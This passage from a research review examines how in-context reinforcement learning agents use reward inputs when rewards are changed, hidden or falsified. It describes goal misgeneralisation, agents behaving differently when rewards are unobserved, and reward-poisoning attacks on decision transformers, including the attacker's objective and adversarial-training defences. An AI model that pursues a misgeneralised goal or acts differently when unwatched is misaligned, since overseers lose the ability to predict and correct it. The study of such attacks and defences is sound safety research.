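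A more likely explanation is the difference in how the two agents were scored during training. An RL² agent that never tries an even arm loses reward in only about 5% of its training tasks, so it has little incentive to keep trying them. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm has no built-in preference for odd arms, so it tries even arms in every task, and a transformer trained to copy it is scored on predicting those pulls too. This would explain why the RL² agent was worse than the transformer at following reward to a new place, even though only the RL² agent was trained to earn reward.

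### Many environments but few rewards

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied how many reward functions the agent met in training. Their test environment, ColorGrid, is a nine-by-nine grid of cells, each with a hidden reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. A hidden scrambling changes the position the agent observes, so a step into the next cell can look like a jump across the room. Each scrambling counts as an environment, and each set of rewards counts as a reward function. The team trained agents on few or many environments combined with few or many reward functions, then gave them six episodes on each test task.

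Agents trained with a variant of RL² did better on new tasks when they had trained on more environments or more reward functions. But they needed many reward functions to generalise, and only a diverse mixture of environments and reward functions closed the gap in performance between training tasks and new ones. The agents learned from fixed records of random behaviour, which puts RL² at some disadvantage, so the trend is more informative than the exact scores.

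The informational condition predicts this trend. In one environment with one reward function, the best cell never moves, so the agent can memorise it. With ten reward functions, the agent needs its rewards only to work out which of the ten it faces. Those ten have at most ten different best cells, so a new reward function would share its best cell with one of them at most about 12% of the time. An agent trained this way does read its reward, but uses it to choose from a small set of behaviours.

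Grigsby and colleagues compared these agents with a behaviour foundation model, which trains without any rewards. This kind of model learns a list of features φ(s) for each state s, and a policy for every reward function that it can write as φ(s)·z, where z is a list of coefficients. When it starts a new task, a separate calculation finds the coefficients that best fit the rewards received so far:

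z* = argmin Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²

The policy then pursues the reward function that z* describes. In a single environment, this method adapted to new reward functions even when few were available for training, because it did not use them. It failed when trained on several environments at once.

The team's own method, MetaBFM, combines both approaches in one network and adds a component that identifies the environment. Two numbers in the network's input set its mode. In reward-following mode, the policy receives the raw rewards and acts like an RL² agent. In reward-inference mode, which the team calls zero-shot mode, the policy receives z* instead of the raw rewards. Both modes share the same weights and training experience, so comparing them shows how the way the policy uses the reward affects its behaviour.

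Grigsby and colleagues made this comparison on MetaWorld, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing buttons and opening doors. They trained on the 45 tasks of a standard split called ML45, with 100 goal positions for each task, or 4,500 configurations in all. In reward-following mode, MetaBFM did about as well on these tasks as ordinary meta-RL. The team then kept the objects in all 50 tasks but replaced the reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. At each step the agent received

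r = 10 × max(0, 1 − d/1.2)

where d is the gripper's distance from the point in metres, or a reward of 20 if it was within 5 centimetres. Moving 12 centimetres closer therefore raised the reward by 1, and the point stayed in the same place throughout the trial.

Success stayed near chance in reward-following mode, but in reward-inference mode it kept improving well beyond the two episodes that made up each training trial. The team had chosen points near places that the gripper reached while exploring, so the movements were within the agent's experience. The rewards also contained enough information to find the point, since reward inference succeeded. The failure was therefore probably due to how training had taught the reward-following mode to use its rewards.

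One plausible cause is that the objects on the table revealed much of each training task. If a door in view always meant that opening it would earn reward, the agent needed its rewards mainly for details such as the exact goal position. The new reward conflicted with what the objects had always indicated. However, the MetaWorld results come from a single training run. Reward inference also has limits, as both modes failed on the five manipulation tasks left out of training.

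### How narrow rewards produce something like a standing goal

Researchers first studied this kind of failure in agents that do not read their reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. This pattern, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

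If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, an agent can collect it without reading its reward, so the reward input is as redundant as the examples in Yin and colleagues' sine-wave experiment. The input would let the agent notice a missing coin and turn back, but training would not teach it to do so.

Grigsby and colleagues tested almost exactly this with a simulated two-legged walker. They trained agents on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints and friction. The agents received their rewards as input throughout, but were rewarded only for walking forward. On new bodies, agents trained with ordinary meta-RL walked well, and MetaBFM's reward-following mode matched them on walking and on the closely related goals of standing and running. The team then rewarded walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch. The ordinary meta-RL agents failed to follow the new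 rewards, while MetaBFM's reward-inference mode kept improving well past the length of the training trials.

The agents had learned to adapt to new bodies but not to new rewards, because only the bodies varied in training. When the task was walking backward, an upright agent earned zero reward for moving forward at one metre per second and half the maximum for standing still, so an agent with a fixed goal of walking forward would have earned less than one that stood still. The low scores don't prove that the agents had such a goal, since an agent that fell over would also score badly, but they do show that the new rewards did not redirect the agents.

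A wider range of training rewards produces a less extreme result. In another test by Grigsby and colleagues, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course. The training goals covered three quarters of the circle, and the agent's rewards were a useful guide to new goals in that region. For goals in the missing quarter, ordinary meta-RL did much worse than reward inference, even though the reward rose steadily as the agent approached the goal. Reward inference was slow, taking more than 20 episodes to level off after training on trials of three episodes. With ordinary meta-RL, the agent here seems to consider a fixed range of goals rather than just one.

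The informational condition also helps explain why the sphere-following agent kept following a misleading partner despite repeated penalties. During training, the partner's route already revealed the correct order, so the penalties added little information. Shah and colleagues note that the agent was also trained to predict the partner's relative position, which would have made the partner even more prominent.

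### Whether more varied training removes the problem

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents sought the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In the reversed bandit, RL² failed even though, about 5% of the time in training, the even arms were more likely to give reward. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but the results show that including exceptions in training does not guarantee that an agent will learn from them.

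Part of the difficulty is that training usually maximises average reward. A CoinRun coin is worth 10, so an agent that misses it in 2% of levels loses only 0.2 per level on average, even though its regret in those levels is the full 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can end up with the wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly generated levels learned wrong goals. Methods that select training levels by regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. For an agent that reads its reward, the same approach would put more weight on tasks in which ignoring the reward leads to high regret.

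The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with a different goal for each stage. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents also learned to value the second goal's new feature less.

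These agents did not observe their rewards, so Brown and Young's results apply to in-context agents only by analogy. The results suggest that adding variety to the rewards after training an in-context agent on a narrow set might not fully remove the preferences that the narrow training produced.

### How far an agent follows a new signal

Lee and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's regret that grows in proportion to C, a limit on how many times more common any task can be at test than it was in training. If a type of task made up 5% of training and 95% of testing, C would be at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the guarantee would be weaker but would still hold. If a test task never occurred in training, no finite C would work and there would be no guarantee.

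Trained networks can generalize beyond what the guarantee covers. In Lee and colleagues' dark room, the transformer found the 20 goals held out of training. It also handled unfamiliar levels of reward noise, and rewards of 0 or 1 after training on continuous ones. But the training goals covered 80% of that room, and changing the noise does not change what the agent should do. The walker and the wind task required behaviour or directions that training had never rewarded, and there the agents' ability to follow the reward signal broke down.

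In-context agents therefore do not always pursue the reward they are given. They can follow a new reward when it resembles those used in training, provided that those varied enough to make the signal useful. Outside that range, an agent may treat an unfamiliar reward as evidence for a familiar task, or ignore it and act on its observations. Fitting an explicit reward function, as MetaBFM does, extends the range, but only to rewards its features can describe and behaviour its policy can already produce.

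## What happens when the reward is taken away

Removing the reward shows how much an agent relies on having a signal at all, while changing it shows whether the agent can follow a new one. Researchers can hide the reward from an agent that trained with it, train a second agent that never receives the reward as an input and compare the two, or design an agent from the start to adapt without reward once training ends. The results of these experiments are not interchangeable, because an agent that trained with the reward input may fail when it disappears, even though an agent trained without that input would have found the same information elsewhere.

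### Retraining without the reward input

Comparing agents trained with and without the reward input gives an estimate of Δ, the most an agent can gain from reading its reward. Each agent can learn to make the best use of the inputs it is given, so the gap between them mainly reflects what the reward adds to the other inputs.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison with an agent called MetaSTAR, which trains on fixed datasets. A transformer reads the record of a task and condenses it into a short description, and a policy chooses actions from that description and the current state. At each step the network normally observes

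oₜ = [sₜ, rₜ₋₁]

which is the current state and the previous reward. The team trained a variant without rₜ₋₁. They then tested both versions offline, with a record collected in advance, and online, where the agent had to collect its own record by exploring.

In Cheetah-Vel, where a simulated animal has to run at a hidden target speed, removing the reward input clearly lowered performance in both the offline and online tests, and more so online. Performance also fell noticeably in Cheetah-Vel-Sparse, where rewards are rarer. In Point-Robot-Sparse, where a point has to reach a hidden goal on a half-circle, the drop was small offline but substantial online. The paper presents these results as learning curves without summary numbers, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

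The offline result in Point-Robot-Sparse makes sense if the pre-collected data already revealed the goal. MetaSTAR's datasets come from policies that differ from task to task, and when a policy heads for the goal, its route shows where the goal is. An agent's own early exploration doesn't provide that information. Removing rₜ₋₁ also changed the variant's training. MetaSTAR trains partly by reconstructing its observations, so without rₜ₋₁ in them, the network no longer had to represent reward.

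Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, ran a similar test on a much larger model. They used Algorithm Distillation to train a 300-million-parameter transformer on 87 simulated control tasks. Instead of recording a real learner, they imitated one by mixing a skilled policy's actions with random noise:

a = (1 − ε) π(s) + ε u

where π(s) is the skilled action, u is a random one, and ε shrinks from 1 to 0 over the record. A model retrained without rewards improved more slowly on the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks and levelled off at a lower score. That it improved at all is not surprising, since the actions in each record become steadily less noisy, and a model can continue that pattern without reading any rewards.

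*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that receive a handful of expert demonstrations of a new task and then attempt it themselves. Leaving out the rewards made almost no difference on five tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. An expert's route through a dungeon already shows what to do, so the reward of 1 at the end adds little.

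An agent can also depend on its reward input for information other than which task it faces. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained recurrent agents to control a simulated walker that could sense its position and joint angles but not its speed. Adding past rewards to the input raised the average return from 981.6 to 1345.0. The agent faced only one task, so it didn't need the rewards to identify the task. They helped because they revealed the walker's speed.

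Ni and colleagues also searched for the best single design for each type of problem. For meta-reinforcement learning, the best design used past rewards as input. For robots with unknown density and friction, the best design used only observations, as one would expect if the robot's movements already reveal these properties.

### Hiding the reward from a trained agent

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, hid the reward from agents that had trained with it. They used the same kind of training as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, in five-by-five grids and tree-shaped mazes. Each location appears as a list of ten numbers, which are new in every test environment, so the network can't recognise any place from training and has to work out from its record of exploration which locations are adjacent.

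As the record gets longer, the network's internal activity comes to resemble a map. To measure this in the grid, Fang and Rajan assigned each pair of squares i and j a similarity of

Kᵢⱼ = 0.8^Dᵢⱼ

where Dᵢⱼ is the number of moves between them. Adjacent squares have a similarity of 0.8, and squares four moves apart have 0.41. The team then checked how well these values matched the similarities between the network's internal states for the same squares.

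The researchers removed the reward by setting r = 0 in every step of the record, then measured the match again. In the grid, the map was largely unaffected. In the tree mazes, the match changed more, although plots of the network's activity still showed the main branches. When present, rewards sometimes pushed the rewarded location away from the others on the map.

The network therefore builds much of its map from the moves in the record, without needing reward. Fang and Rajan's other analyses suggest that the grid agent works out the direction from its current square to the goal and moves that way. With every reward set to 0, it has a map but no goal to aim for. Fang and Rajan did not report how the agents behaved in this condition, so the experiment does not show whether the agents wandered, stopped or went somewhere by default.

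In the tree mazes, such a behavioural test could wrongly suggest that the agent hardly needed reward if it scored single actions. The full maze has 127 locations, with the reward at the end of one branch. The best action is to turn left or right at the six locations on the path from the root to the reward, to stay at the reward itself, and to go back towards the root at the other 120. Fang and Rajan found that their agent strongly favoured going back. If it always went back when the reward was hidden, it would still choose the best action at 94% of locations, but it would end up at the root and never reach the reward.

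In a grid, as in a bandit, a reward of 0 is evidence. A 250-step walk usually covers most of a 25-square grid, so a record of zeros is false evidence that the goal is not on any of the squares visited. A special symbol for "no reading" would avoid this.

In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment always produces a reward, but the agent sometimes sees only a symbol marking the reward as hidden. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. This is the closest work to hiding the reward partway through a task, although its agents learn one task at a time and do not meta-train across many.

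*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should keep watering the plants while the homeowners are away. Agents that learned to predict their rewards could continue their tasks in situations where they no longer saw any rewards. They could also make mistakes by assuming that what earned reward under observation would earn it elsewhere. The agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* is more cautious. If it has tried an action often enough and still cannot see the reward, it assumes the reward is the worst possible and avoids that action. It does this because it can't rule out a bad outcome, but an observer might think it cares only about visible rewards.

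### Agents designed to adapt without reward

A robot may lose its reward signal when it leaves the laboratory, for example because the equipment that measured its walking distance stays behind. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this situation. The method changes the agent's weights, so it is not strictly in-context reinforcement learning, but it shows what an agent needs in order to adapt without reward.

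Policy-gradient learning normally relies on the advantage, which is how much more reward an action led to than expected. NoRML replaces the measured advantage with the output of a second network, A_ψ, which reads only the state, the action and the next state. The update for a new task is

θ_new = θ + θ_offset + α Σ A_ψ(s, a, s′) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's weights, θ_offset is a learned shift that is the same for every task, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop still uses real rewards to train all of these parts. Only the adaptation to a new task does without them.

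In the simplest experiment, a point has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but an unknown rotation changes the direction of every move. After training, A_ψ gave its highest values to moves towards (1, 0), although it never received a reward as input. It did the same when the real reward was only −1 for each step until the point arrived. Under that reward, a standard method that adapts from observed rewards did much worse. In another test, Yang and colleagues swapped the signals to the two hip joints of a simulated running robot. NoRML adapted reasonably well after one trial run, while the standard method needed at least five to do as well.

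NoRML's agent can adapt without reward because its tasks differ in their physics but share the same goal. The agent can observe the physics, and training can store the goal in the weights. Removing the need for reward therefore gave the agent something close to a standing goal. If someone moved the target to (−1, 0), the physics would look the same, and the agent would have no way to learn about the change.

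*Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2024) reduces the experience this approach needs. Its method, UMCNP, uses one real run to infer the physics of the new task, simulates 24 more runs, and applies the NoRML update to all 25. The table compares UMCNP with NoRML on two of the paper's tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Real experience | UMCNP | NoRML |
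|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point | 1 run | −1.02 | −11.49 |
| Balancing a pole with a faulty sensor | 5 steps | 424 | 145 |
| Balancing a pole with a faulty sensor | 50 steps | 427 | 239 |

The point's score is the negative of its distance from the target, summed over ten steps, so a point that never moved would score −10. NoRML scored below −10 after one run and −1.20 after 25 real runs, about the same as UMCNP after one. On a simulated walker with unknown mass and friction, UMCNP averaged 1,845 and NoRML 1,609, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

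UMCNP also changes its weights at test time. Ada and Ugur describe an earlier method for legged robots, Rapid Motor Adaptation, that adapts within an episode by estimating the robot's physical conditions from its recent states and actions, again without reward. An agent can therefore adapt through its context alone without needing a reward input.

Two terms in this field are easy to mix up. Ada and Ugur call their setting "unsupervised meta-testing" because the agent has rewards in training but not at test. Grigsby and colleagues use "unsupervised meta-RL" for the reverse, where the agent trains without rewards and first receives them at test.

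### What failure and persistence show

The simplest explanation for an agent failing without its reward is that it lacks information. Alver and Precup (2021) examined what information an RL² agent carries from one episode to the next in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* They trained a second agent whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode onward, they told this agent which task it was in.

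One task was a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Each trial had ten pulls, each counted as an episode. Both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5 per trial, because the first pull is a guess and the other nine can all be right. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched during the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. Telling the agent its task was therefore as useful as letting it remember what it had learned from its rewards.

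This doesn't prove that the RL² agent had no desire for reward, since an agent that wanted high numbers would find the task's identity just as useful. But it shows why an agent's failure without the reward is weak evidence of such a desire. If an experimenter hid the reward in this bandit from the first pull, every agent would average 5 out of 10, whatever its aims. A better experiment would hide the reward but provide the same information in another form that the agent had learned to read. If performance recovered, the agent had been missing the information rather than the reward itself.

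Persistence is just as easy to misread. If the experimenter hid the reward after the first pull, an agent with a good memory would still average 9.5. It might seem to have a standing goal, but in the next trial it would choose the other arm if that one gave the reward.

### A removal test with varied timing

An experimenter could distinguish memory from a standing goal by hiding the reward at different times and then changing the task without any signal. A 30-pull extension of Alver and Precup's bandit is enough to illustrate this.

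The agent would first need training in which the display sometimes goes blank, showing a symbol that means "no reading", while the outer loop continues to credit the true payouts. Otherwise, the agent might learn that blanks mean no reward. The two arms should also swap occasionally, say with probability q = 0.02 after each pull, so the agent learns that the task can change.

In one test trial, the experimenter makes the agent pull the left arm first, and the display shows 0, so the right arm must be the one that gives reward. The display then goes blank. The experimenter swaps the arms after pull 10, and the display works again from pull 21. The table shows which arm each kind of agent would choose.

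| Pulls | What changes | Evidence user | Standing preference for right | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Display goes blank | Right | Right | Left |
| 11–20 | Left arm now pays | Right | Right | Left |
| 21–30 | Display returns | Right once, then left | Right | Left |

For the first 20 pulls, the evidence user and the agent with a standing preference behave identically. They differ only when the display returns and the right arm shows 0. The evidence user has good reason to stay with the right arm until then. If n pulls have passed since it last saw a reward, the probability that the arms are still the way it remembers them is

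P(n) = ½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, this probability falls to 72% after 20 pulls, but it never drops below one half. The agent would also learn nothing from trying the other arm while the display is blank. If an agent reliably switched soon after the hidden swap over many trials, it would have to be getting information about the arms from something other than the reward.

The experimenter would then repeat the test, varying when the display goes blank and having each arm pay first in half the runs. Over the first ten pulls, the evidence user should average 5 if the display is blank from the start, and 9.5 if it goes blank at any point after the first pull. If payouts were less predictable, its score would rise gradually with the number of rewards it had seen. The agent with a standing preference for the right arm should average 5 no matter when the display goes blank.

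A signal maximiser would probably make the same choices as the evidence user throughout, because the two arms are its only source of high numbers. To tell these two kinds of agent apart, the experimenter would have to show the agent false rewards.

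## What happens when the reward is falsified

An ordinary policy takes no reward as input, so false rewards can mislead it only during training, when rewards change its weights. An in-context agent still takes rewards as input after training, so a few false ones in its context could lead it to choose the wrong arm of a bandit or go to the wrong corner of a room. The effect lasts only as long as the false rewards stay in the context, but someone could cause it without access to the training process.

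Researchers call the deliberate falsification of rewards "reward poisoning", and most of them have studied it during training. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, considers an attacker who alters rewards while a meta-learning agent is training, to steer it towards a policy the attacker wants. Poisoning the rewards of an already trained agent reveals more about what the agent pursues, because it can distinguish an agent that maximises the reward signal from one that uses rewards as evidence and has reason to distrust them.

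### Altering the signal in a frozen network

An early experiment of this kind comes from neuroscience. Many neuroscientists think that the brain chemical dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to act as a fast learning system of its own. The outer loop of RL² trains the inner loop in the same way. They suggest that dopamine might also carry information about recent rewards to the fast system.

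To test this idea, the team simulated an experiment by Stopper and colleagues in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a little food and one that sometimes gave a lot. Stopper and colleagues had blocked or triggered the rats' dopamine as each outcome occurred. In the simulation, the safe lever gave a reward of 1, and the risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. The network first had to pull each lever five times, then made 20 free choices. The part of the network that chose actions received the prediction error instead of the raw reward.

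The researchers trained the network on accurate signals, froze its weights, and then altered the prediction error in three ways. The table shows the average reward each lever would appear to give if the reward itself were changed in the same way.

| Change to the signal | Safe lever | Risky lever, probability 0.125 | Risky lever, probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Subtract 4 when the risky lever pays | 1 | 0 | 0 |
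| Subtract 1 when the safe lever pays | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add 1 when the risky lever fails to pay | 1 | 1.375 | 2.5 |

The network's choices shifted in the directions these averages suggest, much as the rats' choices had. It chose the risky lever less often after the first change and more often after the other two. Since the weights were fixed, the false signal must have affected these choices through the network's internal activity. But training had never included a false signal, so the result doesn't distinguish an evidence user, which would have trusted the altered numbers, from a signal maximiser, which would have pursued them.

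A later experiment complicates the comparison with animals. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice on a task in which the better of two reward ports changed from time to time. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting their dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model in which the cortex uses rewards as evidence about the task's hidden state, without needing dopamine to signal them.

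The mice also illustrate a problem for experiments on artificial agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a network could learn from any input that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice. If an agent ignores a falsified reward number, it may have a standing goal, or it may be learning its actual rewards from another observation that the experimenter forgot to change.

### How an attacker poisons the context

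Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned the rewards of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, which learns to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. At each step the environment produces a true reward r. The agent reads

r̃ = r† with probability ε, and r̃ = r otherwise

where r† is a number chosen by the attacker. The attacker sees the true reward, while the agent sees only r̃ and has no way of knowing whether anyone has altered it. In the main experiments ε is 0.4, so the attacker controls two rewards in every five.

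The basic test is a five-armed bandit with 500 pulls. Each arm's true average is a random number between 0 and 1, and individual payouts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker chooses a fixed shift φ(i) for each arm i, and a poisoned reward from that arm is r† = r + φ(i). To choose its shifts, the attacker maximises

−E[Σ r] − 10 × max(0, ‖φ‖ − B)

where the first term is the agent's expected total of true rewards with its sign reversed, and ‖φ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The second term makes it costly to exceed the budget B, which is 3 in the main experiments. The attacker learns its shifts by trial and error, using the same REINFORCE algorithm that can train an ordinary agent. It gains nothing from steering the agent towards any particular arm, as long as the agent earns less.

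Suppose the best arm has an average of 0.9, the second-best has an average of 0.6, and the attacker spends its whole budget on a shift of −3 for the best arm. The average displayed reward of the best arm is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 3) = −0.3

Falsifying the reward lowers the best arm's displayed average by 1.2. The true averages never differ by more than 1, so the best arm now appears worse than every other arm, and an agent that compares averages will prefer the second-best arm.

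However, the poisoned rewards can be detected. Those from the best arm cluster around −2.1, seven standard deviations below the average of even the worst possible arm. An agent that knows what unpoisoned rewards look like could discard the poisoned ones and recover the arm's true average of 0.9 from the rest.

A general-purpose defence can fail in this case. One robust algorithm in the comparison, a version of Upper Confidence Bound, drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest rewards from each arm before averaging. If it drops 40% from each end, it removes all the false rewards but also the highest true ones, and its estimate for the best arm falls to about 0.57, so it would still choose the second-best arm.

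### How far false rewards lead the agent

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of several bandit algorithms. They also tried random poisoning, which draws the shifts at random within the same budget. The table gives the regret over 500 pulls, measured in true rewards, when 40% of rewards can be poisoned. Choosing arms at random would give an average regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is posterior sampling applied to bandits, and AT-DPT is the team's adversarially trained version of the transformer.

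| Method | No poisoning | Random shifts | Attacker trained against this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Upper Confidence Bound | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The ordinary DPT loses about five times as much reward under attack as it does otherwise. It still does better than Thompson sampling, which might suggest that transformers trained this way have some natural resistance to false rewards.

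A second set of bandits shows that they don't. In these linear bandits, each of ten actions has two features that stay the same in every task, and an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. Only the two weights change between tasks, so the agent can learn something about every action from the reward for one. An attacker trained against the ordinary DPT raised its regret from 3.35 to 71.42. That is about twice the regret of LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, under an attacker trained against LinUCB. Random shifts raised the DPT's regret only to 6.62.

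Both results probably arise because the rewards for all ten actions depend on the same two weights. Ten unrelated shifts seldom resemble the effect of changing those weights, so an agent that fits all ten actions together averages out much of the random error. An attacker that learns can choose shifts that match the effect of a different pair of weights, and the agent then carries the error over to actions it has never tried. Random shifts did much more damage in the five-armed bandits, where each arm's average reward is independent of the others.

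Another test used Darkroom2, a five-by-five version of the dark room with two hidden goals. Over 200 steps, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it stands on one goal and 2 for each step on the other. The attacker can add 1 to a reward, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged. Under attack, the ordinary DPT's average return fell from 306.8 to 143.5, less than the roughly 200 it could have earned by going straight to the lesser goal and staying there.

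In one run midway through adversarial training, the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so that the goal sometimes displayed a 3. The transformer had never seen a 3 in its original training, and after seeing one it settled in a low-reward square. An agent maximising the displayed reward should have stayed at the goal. The transformer seems to have learned what a 1 and a 2 indicate about the room, but not that higher numbers are better in general. After another round of training, the same attack no longer had this effect. This is only one example, and an unfamiliar input can make a network behave erratically for other reasons.

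### Training the agent alongside its attackers

AT-DPT begins as an ordinary DPT and then goes through extra rounds of training against attackers. The team used 200 bandit tasks, each with its own attacker, and 20 rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent plays all the tasks while the attackers poison its rewards. The system keeps two records of each task, one with the rewards the agent read and one with the true rewards.
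2. Each attacker uses the true rewards to adjust its shifts, so that the agent will earn less next time.
3. The transformer trains on the poisoned records. Its target is the action that is really best, supplied by an oracle, which is a source that knows the correct answer for each task.

Adversarial training uses the same loss as the original DPT training, but the record now contains false rewards. The correct answer is still the best action under the true rewards, so it serves the same function as credited reward in RL². An arm's displayed rewards agree with the correct answer in ordinary DPT training, apart from random noise, but often conflict with it in adversarial training. The transformer can then lower its loss only by learning when to discount them.

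AT-DPT's regret rose sharply in the first few rounds and then fell as it learned to recover. The researchers tested it against attackers from separate training runs, which it had not practised against. Its regret was 24.2, less than half that of the ordinary DPT. In Darkroom2, AT-DPT earned 242.2 under attack. Without an attack, it earned 267.4 and the ordinary DPT earned 306.8, so learning to distrust some rewards made the agent worse at using accurate ones in that environment.

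The bandit results also give the clearest evidence so far that an in-context agent can use rewards without simply pursuing high ones. Attackers trained against Thompson sampling raised its regret to 94.3 by making good arms look bad. Against the same attackers, AT-DPT's regret was 29.8. If AT-DPT had chosen the arm with the highest average displayed reward, it should have done about as badly as Thompson sampling. A fixed preference for one arm would not explain its lower regret either, because the best arm changes from task to task.

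In the linear bandits, AT-DPT's regret was 3.89 with honest rewards and 2.49 under attackers trained against it, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. At a poisoning rate of 20%, regret under the same kind of attack was 1.37, and there the ranges don't overlap. The poisoning appears to have helped the agent. A likely reason is that each attacker adapts to its own task, so its changes to the rewards contain information about that task. If attackers usually lower the best action's reward, a suspiciously low reward suggests that the action is good. Similarly, in the bandit with mostly flipped rewards, an evidence user learns to prefer the arm that displays more zeros.

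AT-DPT learned something narrower than a general distrust of rewards. Against random reward shifts in the five-armed bandits, its regret was 38.7, no better than the ordinary DPT's 37.2 and worse than its own result against a deliberate attacker. Its advantage also nearly vanished when Sasnauskas and colleagues reduced the attack budget from 3 to 1 in both training and testing. AT-DPT's regret was then 29.3 under its own attackers, and the ordinary DPT's was 31.6. Small shifts produce rewards that an uncorrupted arm could also have produced, so the agent has little evidence of tampering. Surprisingly, the version trained against these weak attackers had a regret of only 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3. Stronger attacks are easier to recognise, although they do more damage to an agent that takes the rewards at face value.

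An agent trained to imitate a learning algorithm also copies its reliance on the rewards it is shown. The researchers used Algorithm Distillation to train a transformer to copy Thompson sampling, then tested both against attackers trained to mislead the ordinary DPT. The transformer's regret was 84.5, only a little better than Thompson sampling's 97.8. Training such a transformer to resist poisoning would require learning histories in which the source algorithm improves despite false rewards, and these are hard to collect.

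### Attackers that respond to the agent

The attackers described so far apply the same shift to an arm throughout the 500 pulls, so the agent has a stable pattern to detect. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which are transformers that read the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing the next false reward. Such an attacker could, for example, leave an arm alone until the agent relies on it. The next table gives regret in five-armed bandits under attackers trained against AT-DPT, again with 40% of rewards open to poisoning.

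| Agent | No poisoning | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT trained on fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT trained on adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training on fixed attackers gave almost no protection against an adaptive one. The gap between 88.1 and 97.9 is well within the uncertainty of about 20 on each figure. Training on adaptive attackers helped a great deal, but the resulting agent did worse against fixed attackers and probably also with honest rewards. The researchers suggest choosing training attacks to match those expected in use, or mixing several kinds, which they had not tried. An agent that seems to weigh evidence carefully under one kind of falsification can therefore follow false rewards under another.

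Adversarial training also depends heavily on the oracle. When the team replaced a random 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm, AT-DPT's regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. The designer of a simulated bandit can provide correct answers because they know every arm's true average, but no one can provide them for tasks that nobody knows how to do well. The original DPT work suggests that a designer without an oracle could take actions from another reinforcement learning agent that performs well, but that agent might also be misled if its rewards are poisoned.

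The same architecture can therefore follow false rewards or discount them, depending on whether its training separated the reward it read from the reward that determined the right answer. The transformer learned that its rewards were unreliable from the oracle during training, rather than working it out for itself, and its weights stored this information as expectations about how rewards go wrong.

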